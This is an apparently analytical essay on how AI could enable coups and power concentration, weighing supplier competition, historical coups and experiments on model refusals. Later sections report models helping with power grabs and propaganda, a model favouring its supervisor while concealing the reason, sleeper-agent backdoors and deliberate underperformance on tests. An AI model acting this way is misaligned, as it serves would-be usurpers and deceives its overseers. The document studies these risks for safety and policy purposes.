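With a single supplier, the plot's chance of success is 0.3. With three suppliers, that chance falls by about nine tenths if the plot needs all of them and by about a quarter if it needs two, but it more than doubles if any one is enough.

The plot against the newspaper needs all three models to comply if each office uses a different supplier and no human official can do the work of a model that refuses.

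Controlling two suppliers' models would be enough to seize power if the army, the police and the border force each had a different supplier and any two forces could overpower the third. Controlling two models would also defeat a safeguard that submits each sensitive order to three models and follows the majority.

A usurper who can choose among suppliers needs only one that will comply. A president who wants a list of critics to investigate, for example, can ask one model after another until one agrees to compile it. One supplier may also be enough for a coup if its machines can seize the capital while everyone else's do nothing. Having more suppliers makes this kind of plot easier. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance of complying, the chance that at least one complies rises from 66 per cent with three suppliers to 83 per cent with five.

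All this assumes the usurper doesn't already control a supplier. The chief executive of one of the three companies may be able to rely on that company's model and need help only from the other two.

| The plot needs | A usurper who controls none of the three | A chief executive who controls one |
|---|---|---|
| All three suppliers | 0.027 | 0.09 |
| Any two | 0.216 | 0.51 |
| Any one | 0.657 | 1 |

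If a chief executive controlled the only supplier, the chance would be 1 in every row. Competition is therefore a strong obstacle to a chief executive whose plot also needs rivals' products, but no obstacle if their own product is enough.

Even in the favourable cases, a few suppliers are a poor substitute for a large workforce as a check on power. If an order needs 60 of 100 independent officials to comply, and each complies with probability 0.3, its chance of success is about one in two billion. With ten suppliers, of which six must comply, the chance is about 5 per cent. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* argues that AI lets capital replace labour, and that the ownership of capital is much more concentrated than the ability to work. A competitive market with three suppliers still leaves three companies doing work that once required thousands of people to cooperate.

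The suppliers may not be independent, either. Suppose there is an even chance that all three models respond identically, perhaps because their developers trained them in similar ways, and an even chance that they respond independently. A plot that needs all three then succeeds about 16 per cent of the time instead of 3 per cent. Half the benefit of having three suppliers is lost, even though each model is as likely to refuse as before. Experiments can measure how similar rival models are.

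### Whether the rivals would last

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve all of it more cheaply than several firms could. This tends to happen when a business costs a lot to set up and little to expand, as with a water network. Training a leading model is a very large fixed cost, and the developer can then sell access to as many copies as its computers can run.

For example, suppose training costs $10 billion, running the model costs $1 per job, and customers want 10 billion jobs done before the model becomes obsolete. A single supplier breaks even at $2 per job. Three suppliers with equal shares must each pay for training and spread that cost over a third of the jobs, so each needs to charge $4. One of them could cut its price, win the others' customers and eventually become the only supplier.

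Now suppose that running the model costs $20 per job because each job takes much more computation. A single supplier needs $21 per job and three suppliers need $23. Monopoly now saves less than a tenth, and a government might be willing to pay the difference to keep three suppliers. The cost argument for monopoly therefore weakens as training's share of spending falls.

Other pressures favour the largest firms. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) points to their control of computing power, data and specialised chips, and to network effects, in which a product becomes more useful as more people use it. It argues that companies with this much market power begin to set rules that public bodies used to set.

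Noahpinion adds that customers who face an opponent need the best available model. If criminals attack a bank with the best hacking model, the bank needs one at least as good to find its own weaknesses before they do. The same applies to lawsuits, fraud prevention and financial trading. A cheaper model that is six months behind may be fine for answering letters but useless for these jobs, so the money goes to the top few companies. Armies and intelligence services, the customers whose independence matters most in a coup, are in the same position.

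Cotra worries that AI that speeds up AI research could suddenly turn a small lead into a large one. As long as all companies progress at about the same steady rate, a company three months behind lacks three months' worth of improvements. If research becomes much faster, the same three months contain many more improvements.

Suppose the leader's models take over its research three months before its nearest rival's do, and research then runs nine times as fast as before. Davidson gave a 40 per cent chance to three years of progress in four months, which implies this pace. By the time the rival's models can do the same, the leader has made 27 months' worth of progress at the old rate. The rival is still three months behind, but the gap in what the two companies' models can do is nine times as large. The rival could still catch up if the leader ran out of easy improvements, and 80,000 Hours notes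 that the acceleration might be weak or end quickly.

If one company did gain a very large lead, Cotra thinks other companies' models might be useless as a defence. Police forces and armies would have to depend on the leader's AI, even for protection against it. The company could train its AI to obey the chief executive and sell it to the government, which would then be relying on something like a staff of foreign double agents. It could also sell nothing and use its best models privately to develop weapons, and government departments wouldn't be protected against that by having divided their contracts carefully.

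Keeping several companies evenly matched would prevent this, but Cotra argues that regulators would find it hard to engineer such a balance precisely. She also argues that a close race leaves companies less time to make their models safe, which raises the risk that AI systems themselves take control. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a sole developer would have no competitor pushing it to cut corners, but argues that regulation, international agreements and technical work could reduce these dangers without a monopoly. It adds that the struggle to become the sole developer might make companies and governments more reckless.

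### One government and all the suppliers

A competitive market can still have one dominant customer. A head of government who controls military and police contracts can reward suppliers that comply and punish those that refuse. The US administration used both approaches with Anthropic in 2026, when it designated the company a supply chain risk and mentioned other vendors that had not raised the same concerns.

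If such threats raise each supplier's chance of complying from 0.3 to 0.9, a plot that needs all three succeeds 73 per cent of the time. If the government can instead pick the most obedient supplier, the plot needs only one, and even the original 0.3 gives it a 66 per cent chance of success. Suppliers that refuse also lose income, so after several rounds of contracts the survivors may be the ones that seldom refuse. But a company might win other customers by showing that it resists pressure, and some officials may prefer a supplier whose products they can trust to follow the law. Even so, a firm that depends on government sales has an obvious reason to comply.

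A government might also merge the suppliers or take control of them. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the United States fears that China will overtake it and puts all American AI development under a council of officials and company leaders. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and provides the council's security systems and AI advisers. Those advisers quietly favour the company. When the president tries to block its merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict disaster and the attempt fails. The company thus gains influence over the government through the system the government created to control AI.

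Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and worries that the executive branch could then decide in detail which values developers train into their models and when they release them. Milder state involvement is already under discussion. *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that senior Trump administration officials have discussed taking equity stakes in major AI companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested giving the government shares voluntarily. A shareholding would give the state a financial interest in the success of the companies it is supposed to regulate, though it wouldn't by itself let officials change a model's instructions.

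In slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan argues that many proposed defences against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would concentrate corporate and government power and make society less resilient. Licensing only a few developers might be one example. It could keep terrorists from getting dangerous models, but it could also leave a future president with only a few companies to pressure. 80,000 Hours similarly acknowledges that stronger government oversight could make a takeover by officials easier, even as it makes one by a company harder.

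### Proposals for keeping power divided

Cotra suggests two rules that don't require regulators to keep companies evenly matched. The first would make AI companies sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. A company could then not keep a far better AI workforce to itself, however large its lead. The second would make companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and set up internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise. An outside body would have to verify that companies follow both rules.

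The sales rule is hard to reconcile with caution about dangerous abilities. Noahpinion describes Anthropic delaying the wide release of its Mythos model because it was too good at hacking, so that the company could first use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. A strict version of Cotra's rule would have forced Anthropic to either sell Mythos to everyone at once or not use it. Regulators could allow a short delay or limit early sales to vetted customers, but they would then have to decide who gets temporary privileged access. The rule also wouldn't help customers who can't afford to run many copies.

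The rule on obeying the law is aimed at company chiefs. It would help against a president who gave plainly illegal orders, but less if the legislature was willing to change the law or judges were willing to reinterpret it.

Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. They add that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Both measures are needed, because equipping brigades through different companies would do little to hinder a president who commands them all.

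How a government divides the work among suppliers also affects the risk of a coup. Each of three suppliers could equip one brigade with all its drones, targeting software and communications. Any one brigade might then be enough for a coup if the others stayed in their barracks. Alternatively, one supplier could provide the drones, another the system that authorises their use, and a third the system that keeps an independent record and can halt them. A plotter would then need all three. On the earlier figures, a coup would have a 66 per cent chance of success under the first plan and a 3 per cent chance under the second.

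Armies have a practical reason to dislike the second plan. If each system works 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all three work at once only about 97 per cent of the time, so the drones would be unavailable about three times as often as with one system. Each supplier could also stop a lawful operation by withdrawing its part. Governments can reduce that danger by keeping the software on their own machines, but this again shifts control from the companies to whoever runs the machines.

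Davidson and colleagues also recommend giving several independent bodies access to powerful AI, and avoiding a single centralised AI project unless it is needed to reduce other risks. They consider the danger of a coup significantly higher with one leading project, but still serious with several. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power. Some would be harder to remove than others, because no one person can switch off government oversight or contract terms that a supplier enforces technically. Safeguards might also stop some leaders from considering a takeover by denying them an obvious opportunity.

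### How likely researchers think it is

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. The November post also appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, which published Davidson and colleagues' report, so the estimate isn't wholly independent of their work.

More than half of the 23 per cent comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader allying with a leading AI company. The leaders of AI companies account for about 8 percentage points. nonplus gives them a lower figure mainly because a company has to overcome its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. If this is right, rival suppliers address the smaller part of the problem, because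 they would do little to stop an autocrat who controls every supplier in the country or a president who needs only one company as a partner.

The 23 per cent estimate is conditional on two large assumptions: that superintelligence arrives this century, and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is an even chance that both happen, these scenarios add about 11.5 percentage points to the overall risk. The estimate is also for a small group controlling the future of humanity, which is far more extreme than taking over one country. Under the same assumptions, the chance that a small group takes over at least one country should therefore be no lower than 23 per cent. The estimate doesn't separate out the risk that depends on many institutions sharing one model.

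These are largely personal judgements. nonplus describes the ranges as wide and says they come from a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model that also takes gut estimates as inputs. The model can make the judgements more consistent with one another but not more accurate.

Another LessWrong post, *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, estimates a probability of more than 50 per cent that current trends lead to stable autocracy by default. It bases this on a simulation of how quickly AI displaces workers and how slowly public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure respond. In the base case, the opportunity to intervene closes around 2027. The post says it is probably wrong in specific ways and invites criticism of the model's assumptions. Its higher figure doesn't directly contradict the lower one, because stable autocracy is a much broader outcome than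 control by fewer than 25 people and the two posts start from different assumptions.

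## What past coups and refusals show

Probability estimates for an AI-enabled takeover are mostly judgement, because nobody has tried one. But people have tried to seize states without AI hundreds of times, and they usually needed soldiers and officials to go along. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of a 2020 book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin, so human soldiers have often failed to stop a coup once it began. The figure understates how much they restrain plotters, though, because it excludes coups that generals considered but abandoned when their officers would have refused. Davidson told AXRP that coups are very rare in robust democracies. He said American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too.

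### Soldiers who join the likely winner

Singh's *Seizing Power* examines 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000 and draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. All but one of its detailed case studies come from Ghana, which, according to Lawfare, had ten coups or attempts between 1967 and 1981. The exception is the failed Soviet coup of 1991.

Most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took in a coup. They chose the side they thought would win, to protect themselves and the soldiers under them. The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, explains that Singh therefore rejects earlier comparisons of a coup to an election, in which each side tries to persuade officers that its cause is right. Singh also rejects the comparison to a battle, which the more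 capable side wins, because soldiers on the two sides belong to the same country and don't want to ruin it, so they usually surrender or flee when they start to lose.

Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Suppose an officer loses nothing if he ends up on the winning side, loses 10 if he joins a coup that fails, and loses 5 if he opposes one that succeeds. Suppose also that helping the plotters costs his conscience an amount *c*. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, he joins when

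$$10(1-p)+c<5p,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{10+c}{15}.$$

An officer with no opinion of the plotters joins if he thinks they have more than a 67 per cent chance of succeeding. Mild disapproval (*c* = 1) raises this threshold only to 73 per cent. Either officer would join if a radio report that the capital had fallen raised his estimate from 30 to 90 per cent. An officer with stronger disapproval (*c* of 5 or more) refuses even if he is certain that the coup will succeed.

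Plotters hurry to the radio station so that they appear in control and certain to win. Singh finds a strong correlation between the ability to do this and success. He thinks plotters should use the broadcast to say that the army has already joined, not to argue that their cause is just. Davidson described another tactic from Singh's book on the AXRP podcast. The plotters call a meeting of senior commanders, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence for support. Coups led by senior generals succeed more often, and Singh thinks this is because the generals have the connections to control what everyone else believes.

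Officers who hear the same convincing broadcast may all join a coup that most of them dislike, much as copies of one model might all accept the same order. This makes a human army more like an army of copies.

However, officers act alike because they share a belief about who will win, and an opponent can change that belief within hours. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a major television station and broadcast to the nation, as Singh would have recommended. Orbach describes how President Erdogan, whom they had failed to kill, replied through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the coup. If copies act alike because of their training, such news might not change their behavior. That would help a plotter who had trained them to obey him but hinder one who hadn't, because a model with no career or family to protect may have little reason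 to join the likely winner.

Mitchell Sutton, a strategic analyst who reviewed the book, considers Singh's data uniformly high in quality. Orbach has more doubts, pointing out that the sample starts in 1950 and so contains many African and Latin American coups but few from Europe, China or Japan, and that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from one country. Asking officers why they chose a side is also a problem, because a man who backed the losers on principle may later find it safer to say that he misjudged the odds. Singh's finding that soldiers tend to follow the likely winner seems sound, but the claim that their convictions hardly matter seems less so.

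### When refusal mattered and when it didn't

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the resistance from the parliament building in Moscow. The plotters had far more force. According to Singh, as summarised by Orbach, Yeltsin's side used misinformation to convince the public, the army and the politicians that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting in large numbers. The plotters themselves became almost certain that their soldiers would disobey, so they cancelled the attack on the parliament at the last moment. The coup collapsed shortly afterwards.

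The plotters stopped because they expected soldiers to refuse an order to attack, but they never found out whether the soldiers would have refused. With an automated force, they could have tested the order privately on one copy of the model. If that copy had complied, Yeltsin's rumours would have given them little reason to hesitate, unless they suspected that someone had tampered with the other copies.

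In Germany in 1944, by contrast, the army's obedience saved a dictator. On 20 July a group of officers tried to kill Hitler and use the army to overthrow his regime. In the early afternoon, while nobody was sure whether he was alive, the conspirators influenced many officers by assuring them that the whole army had joined the plot. But the conspirators failed to take the radio stations, and later that afternoon the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced on the radio that Hitler had survived. Even some of the conspirators' supporters then began to desert. Orbach quotes a historian who described that day as Nazi Germany's last ballot, in which only the generals voted and almost all of them chose Hitler.

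This partly fits Singh's theory, but Orbach argues that ideology shaped what both sides expected. The conspirators and their opponents believed that ordinary soldiers admired Hitler too much to follow their generals against him while he lived. In the inequality above, the soldiers had a high *c*, and an officer who knew this would put *p* close to zero whatever he thought of Hitler. The regime depended on a vast number of people who could have refused, but very few did when refusing might have ended the dictatorship. A human workforce restrains a ruler only if enough of its members object and expect others to act on their objections.

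The failure of Japan's February 1936 coup depended even more on one man, the emperor. Junior officers leading more than a thousand soldiers assassinated political and military leaders and occupied large parts of central Tokyo. The army's senior leaders were divided, and in the first hours those who favoured the coup were better placed than those who opposed it. Then the emperor ordered the generals to put it down, and said that if they didn't, he would lead the Imperial Guard against the rebels himself. Even the rebels regarded his authority as divine. The generals who had sympathised with them withdrew their support, and the coup was over within days.

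Obedience to the emperor stopped this coup, but it might have guaranteed the success of one he supported. Similarly, a model trained to treat one official's word as final would stop any plot the official opposed but carry out any plot he led.

Executive takeovers by elected leaders have met less resistance than military coups. Davidson's example on AXRP is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but many observers considered it authoritarian by 2020. He says such leaders generally fill the courts and legislature with loyalists and change the law to move power to the executive. They have years to find officials who will comply, so one official's refusal offers little protection. Davidson still thinks AI would make these takeovers easier, because leaders today need an ideology and plausible justifications to keep their supporters, which limits how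 openly they can grab power. If he is right, AI would mainly make an existing route faster and less constrained, whereas in a military coup it could remove the risk of refusal, which has sometimes decided the outcome.

### Rival forces

Many rulers protect themselves from their armies by keeping other armed forces, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a civilian militia, outside the regular chain of command. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. It is the closest historical parallel to the idea that a state could use AI systems from rival suppliers to check one another.

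*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) compares countries' security forces over time and adds case studies of sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed. De Bruin finds that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the army with rival forces. This might be because the forces' commanders rarely meet, which makes it harder for plotters to agree on a plan. Rival forces might also resist a coup because a new regime may disband or demote them. The case studies provide much more evidence of resistance than of planning problems. De Bruin also finds that the army's strength correlates only weakly with counterbalancing and with coup success, so it is less likely to explain the result.

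Rival forces don't seem to deter coup attempts. De Bruin finds in her book that the risk of an attempt rises in the year after a ruler creates a new force. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), she attributes this to resentment within the army. But as The Strategy Bridge notes, she acknowledges that she can't rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup. The type of force may also matter. New militias and intelligence services raise the risk, while new presidential guards and militarised police have no statistically significant effect.

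An armed counterweight also makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. De Bruin contrasts two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that led to civil war. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she says that counterbalancing can also weaken an army's ability to fight and encourage repression of civilians.

A ruler could therefore gain little overall from counterbalancing the military with a rival force. Suppose the chance of a coup attempt is 4 per cent a year and half of attempts succeed, so the ruler has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing power to a coup. If a rival force cuts the success rate to 30 per cent but causes enough resentment to raise the chance of an attempt to 6 per cent, the chance of losing power falls only to 1.8 per cent, and the risk of civil war rises. A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute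 Oslo (PRIO) writes that his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

A presidential guard resists a coup because its members would lose their positions under a new regime, but an AI model from a different supplier has no position to lose, unless its training gives it something like that motive. Its supplier might lose a contract, and the institution that uses it might lose its independence, but these interests can stop a coup only if the supplier or the institution controls the copies when it happens. If one government office writes the instructions for all the models, buying them from separate suppliers gives the state neither of De Bruin's two sources of protection.

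Rival AI forces could also increase the danger of civil war. The soldiers Singh describes often give up early because they don't want to kill their compatriots. Two automated forces might keep fighting unless their developers had trained them to stop. That is a reason to split each brigade's systems among suppliers, as in the earlier drone example, so that one supplier's system can block an operation without attacking anyone.

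Rulers also use counterbalancing to stay in power, and many of those who do are autocrats. A presidential guard does not protect against the president it serves, and might help him close the parliament. De Bruin's evidence therefore gives some support to using rival systems to defend against a coup by one part of the security forces, but none to the idea that they would restrain a head of government who commands them all.

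### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Police have used facial recognition for long enough that researchers can measure its political effects. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied its use in Chinese prefectures, the level of local government below the province. They collected records of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats reported between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which public security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies.

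Police buy more facial recognition where they already face unrest, so comparing unrest in places with more and less of the technology would be misleading. After a quarter in which unrest was one standard deviation higher, a prefecture bought about 0.2 standard deviations more. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather, such as thunder and rain, which helped to predict whether a prefecture would have unrest when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Police purchases don't affect the weather, so the researchers could test whether the same conditions produced less unrest where police already had more facial recognition.

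A one-standard-deviation increase in facial recognition reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both facial recognition and surveillance cameras reduced it by at least half. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect. This is evidence against the explanation that well-run places happened to have both more technology and less unrest.

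The result for facial recognition alone is less certain than the result for the combination. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level in two of the four versions of the analysis. Although nobody controlled the weather, local governments chose how much technology to buy, so some other difference between them could explain part of the effect. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

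They also found that a year after a police department bought facial recognition, it hired significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of its recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some evidence that AI can reduce the number of people a government needs to control its population. But people still had to make the arrests. The study measured unrest among citizens, not disobedience among police, so it can't show whether the remaining officers were more willing to follow orders.

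None of this required a single shared model, since the police and other public security bodies bought from 1,095 companies. Competition among these suppliers didn't stop the technology from strengthening the state's control, because all of them were willing to sell to it. The contracts also helped the industry grow. In the two years after its first contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company developed about ten more software products (49 per cent more) than it otherwise would have.

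### Regimes that still needed people

All the rulers and plotters in these studies still needed large numbers of soldiers, police and officials. Singh's data can show what makes one human army more likely than another to join a coup, but not how often coups would succeed if the plotters needed almost nobody. The Chinese study doesn't show this either, because a police force that hires fewer patrol officers can still refuse an order. The effect of automation also may not be gradual. If half of an army could still stop a coup, replacing the other half might change little, but replacing a few more units might remove that ability altogether.

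People can also restrain a regime after it has taken power. Davidson told the AXRP podcast about a military government in Ghana that met such widespread dissatisfaction that it eventually gave way to a more democratic one. The soldiers couldn't make the country function well while so much of society refused to cooperate. He thinks that with sufficiently capable AI, they might have managed without those people.

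## Experiments on whether models refuse, and whom they serve

The officers Singh interviewed mostly backed the side they expected to win. A model's response to the same order depends on its developer's training and on its instructions. Developers publish some of their aims, and researchers have tested what models do when asked for help with cheating, propaganda or gaining power.

### What developers say models should refuse

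Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes in detail the values and behavior that the company intends Claude to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay on the California Law Review's website, highlights a passage saying that Claude, like a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, should refuse to help with "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself asks. So Anthropic wants copies of Claude to refuse such requests from a ruler, as people would once have done.

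OpenAI sets narrower limits. Its *Model Spec* (2025) has a short list of red-line principles, under which nobody should use the company's models for "critical and high severity harms" such as crimes against humanity. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) cites a further OpenAI commitment that its models should not erode civic participation. When instructions conflict, a chain of command determines which take priority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society. Doing so would require it to judge moral questions across a very wide range of other people's work.

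Suppose a minister uses twenty permitted requests to build a case against a newspaper. A model trained to look for illegitimate concentrations of power might detect the purpose of the requests taken together. A model that mainly checks that each instruction comes from someone entitled to give it and crosses no red line would probably help with all twenty. But the first model would apply its developer's idea of legitimacy to the ministry's work, and governments may not accept that from a supplier.

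### Law-following AI

The law could provide a standard that depends less on a developer's own values. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law. It defines agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. Such systems could therefore commit the many crimes that people commit with computers. An earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines a law-following AI as one that rigorously complies with a defined set of human laws, interprets them using legal methods, and treats them as applying to it just as they apply to a person. It does this even if the person it works for doesn't want it to.

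*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that AI agents obey the law before giving them any government power. If this verification worked, the copies at every police station would refuse a chief's order to search a newspaper without a warrant.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law could give AI agents duties without giving them the rights of a person. This responds to an objection lawyers may raise, that an AI agent can't have legal duties because it is neither a person nor a company. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the legal basis for such duties and whether developers have the technical means to make a model obey the law.

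Even a model that reliably tried to obey the law might lack the information it needs to do so. For example, a tax audit of a newspaper is lawful if a risk score selected the paper, but probably unlawful if a minister selected it as a punishment. In both cases, the tax office's copy of the model might receive the same instruction to check the paper's last three returns. Any written evidence of the motive would be in the ministry. In a constitutional crisis, the missing information may be who holds office, and the copy's operators could show it a forged court ruling.

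A copy of the model could refuse whenever it was in doubt, but it would then refuse many lawful orders too. Suppose a tax office issues 100,000 audit orders a year and 100 of them are political. A copy that refuses 90 per cent of the political orders and 2 per cent of the lawful ones would block 90 political audits and 1,998 lawful ones. The office would have a legitimate reason to ask for a less cautious model, and a minister who wanted the political audits to go ahead could make the same request.

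Giving the copies a way to check facts would help. For example, a police copy might refuse to plan any search until it found the warrant in a court-controlled register. It would then need much less judgment, though the register would be only as independent as the courts. Such checks would work better for warrants than for audits, because no register records why a minister wanted a newspaper audited.

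### How often models refuse

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports experiments in which participants delegated tasks to human or machine agents and could ask them to cheat. Some of the machine agents were large language models that took instructions in ordinary language. Participants didn't always ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. But when given the same instructions to cheat fully, the machines were far more likely than the human agents to comply. A prohibition written for the particular task reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

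Unusually, these experiments compare models with people, and the results count against the hope that models will refuse wherever officials would have. But the experiments tested cheating, and a person who would fudge a report for an employer might still refuse to arrest a journalist. The result for task-specific prohibitions may matter more for a government, because these prohibitions have to be written by someone who knows the task. That is usually the deployer, and a minister who controls the deployer can have them left out.

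*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested whether 17 models from eight providers would help with propaganda, using material from more than 2,100 real information operations in which authoritarian states tried to influence public opinion in other countries. Most of the models helped at least some of the time. Some invented details that made the original claim more harmful, while others complied but toned it down. Unlike an official who refuses outright, a model that tones down what it writes might hinder a propagandist without alerting anyone.

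Martorell and colleagues wrote 576 requests in which a user wants to gain power, wants someone else to lose it, or wants to take it from someone else. The settings included government, work, the media and family life. They added 192 control requests that models often decline but that don't shift power, such as requests for dark fiction. They sent all of the requests to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones.

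| Request | Share refused, average of 24 models |
|---|---|
| User gains power and nobody loses it | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| User takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| User takes power from an individual | 13.8% |
| User takes power from a society | 41.3% |
| Control requests | 20.3% |

The models refused more often when more was at stake, rejecting requests to help take power from a society three times as often as requests to help take it from an individual. Refusals of the control requests did not rise in this way. All 24 models refused power grabs more often than either of the other two kinds of power-shifting request. Models also refused users who already had a dominant position slightly more often than newcomers, which is encouraging if the user is a head of government.

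Even so, the models helped with more than half of the attempts to take power from a society. The most compliant model refused an average of 1.0 per cent of power-shifting requests and the least compliant refused 35.1 per cent, so someone free to choose a supplier would rarely be refused. The models that refused power grabs most often also tended to refuse the control requests most often. Much of the difference between models therefore seems to come from general caution, which developers have a commercial reason to reduce.

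None of the requests stated a method, and none was plainly illegal or harmful. Models might refuse more often if asked to help close a parliament by force, but Martorell and colleagues left unethical means to later work. Other features of the test probably made refusal look more common than it would be in practice. The models answered with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and in a preliminary check of eight models, switching it on reduced refusals on average. The test also counted only the first answer to each request, so it missed any help a user could get by persisting.

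In an automated government, copies would receive many of their orders from other copies. Martorell and colleagues rewrote their requests so that the user claimed to be an AI agent, and the odds of refusal roughly doubled for every kind of power-shifting request. This might slow a plot that relied on copies passing orders to one another. But a plotter who writes the copies' instructions could tell them to present each order as coming from a human official.

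Refusal can also work against a ruler's opponents. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that authoritarian control of information reappears in models' guardrails. It tests how models respond to requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, using English for all models and also Chinese for those from Chinese developers. A model that refused to help both a minister planning a purge and the citizens organising against him would still favour the minister, because he has a staff to help him and the citizens may have only the model.

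None of these experiments tests what happens when copies of a model do all the jobs in a ministry or police force and an unlawful order is sent down the chain of command, and nobody seems to have published one that does. Davidson and colleagues recommend stress-testing whole systems as well as single models. Without such tests, nobody knows whether copies that refuse an order when tested alone would still refuse it after a hundred other copies had apparently agreed.

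### Whom a model works for

A ruler may not need to give an unlawful order if the copies already favour whoever controls them. Many of the important steps in an executive takeover are judgment calls, such as which agency to cut or which official to investigate. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether a model's advice depends on who is in charge of it.

Researchers asked eight models to advise a fictional company on whether to fund an investment. They told the models that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The company was about to clear this target in half the trials and miss it by $30,000 in the other half. Cutting a research or marketing budget would close the gap but reduce long-term value. Every model had instructions to be objective. The only other differences between trials were a couple of sentences saying whether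 the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and a request to address its recommendation to that recipient.

When the bonus was at risk, models recommended cutting an additional 8.1 per cent of the budget on average if they reported to the chief executive, 3.5 per cent if they reported to the board, and 4.3 per cent if they reported to the auditor. For decisions about equipment, which didn't affect the bonus, putting the target at risk made no detectable difference, whichever of the three the models reported to.

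The gap between the chief executive's models and the others measures the effect of the reporting line itself. Compared with the auditor's models, the gap is 3.8 per cent of the budget, or about $3,000 on these projects, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In a more convincing follow-up with four of the models, the recommended cut rose by 12.2 per cent of the budget when the bonus went to the model's own supervisor, compared with 4.2 per cent when it went to another executive.

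Only five of the eight models showed a significant response under the chief executive, and the models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not. Most of the eight were small or old by late 2026, and So and Imas chose the panel to include some models they expected to respond strongly, so the average is weak evidence about models in general. Still, none of the models had an instruction to favour anyone. In one trial, a model calculated in its reasoning that the cut would earn the chief executive his bonus and added that this should not drive the decision. It then recommended the cut to him for other reasons, without mentioning either point.

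A police minister who read such advice might take it as independent support for what he already wanted. Human advisers also flatter their superiors, but to differing degrees, and an official who loses an argument may take it to a journalist. More specific instructions reduced the models' bias, but a generic disclosure of the conflict of interest didn't remove it. Whoever writes the copies' instructions would have to add either one.

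### Auditing models for hidden aims

Someone who wants copies of a model to serve them against their own institution's wishes would need to give the model a secret loyalty and get it past auditors. The 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, showed that a model could keep a planted behavior through the safety training developers used at the time, and that some of this training could hide the behavior instead of removing it. Later researchers found that fairly simple measurements of such a model's internal activity could detect the behavior.

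In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which one group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and other teams tried to discover it. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The objective was to exploit flaws in the model's own training process, not to serve a person. In another 2025 game, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones deliberately underperforming on tests.

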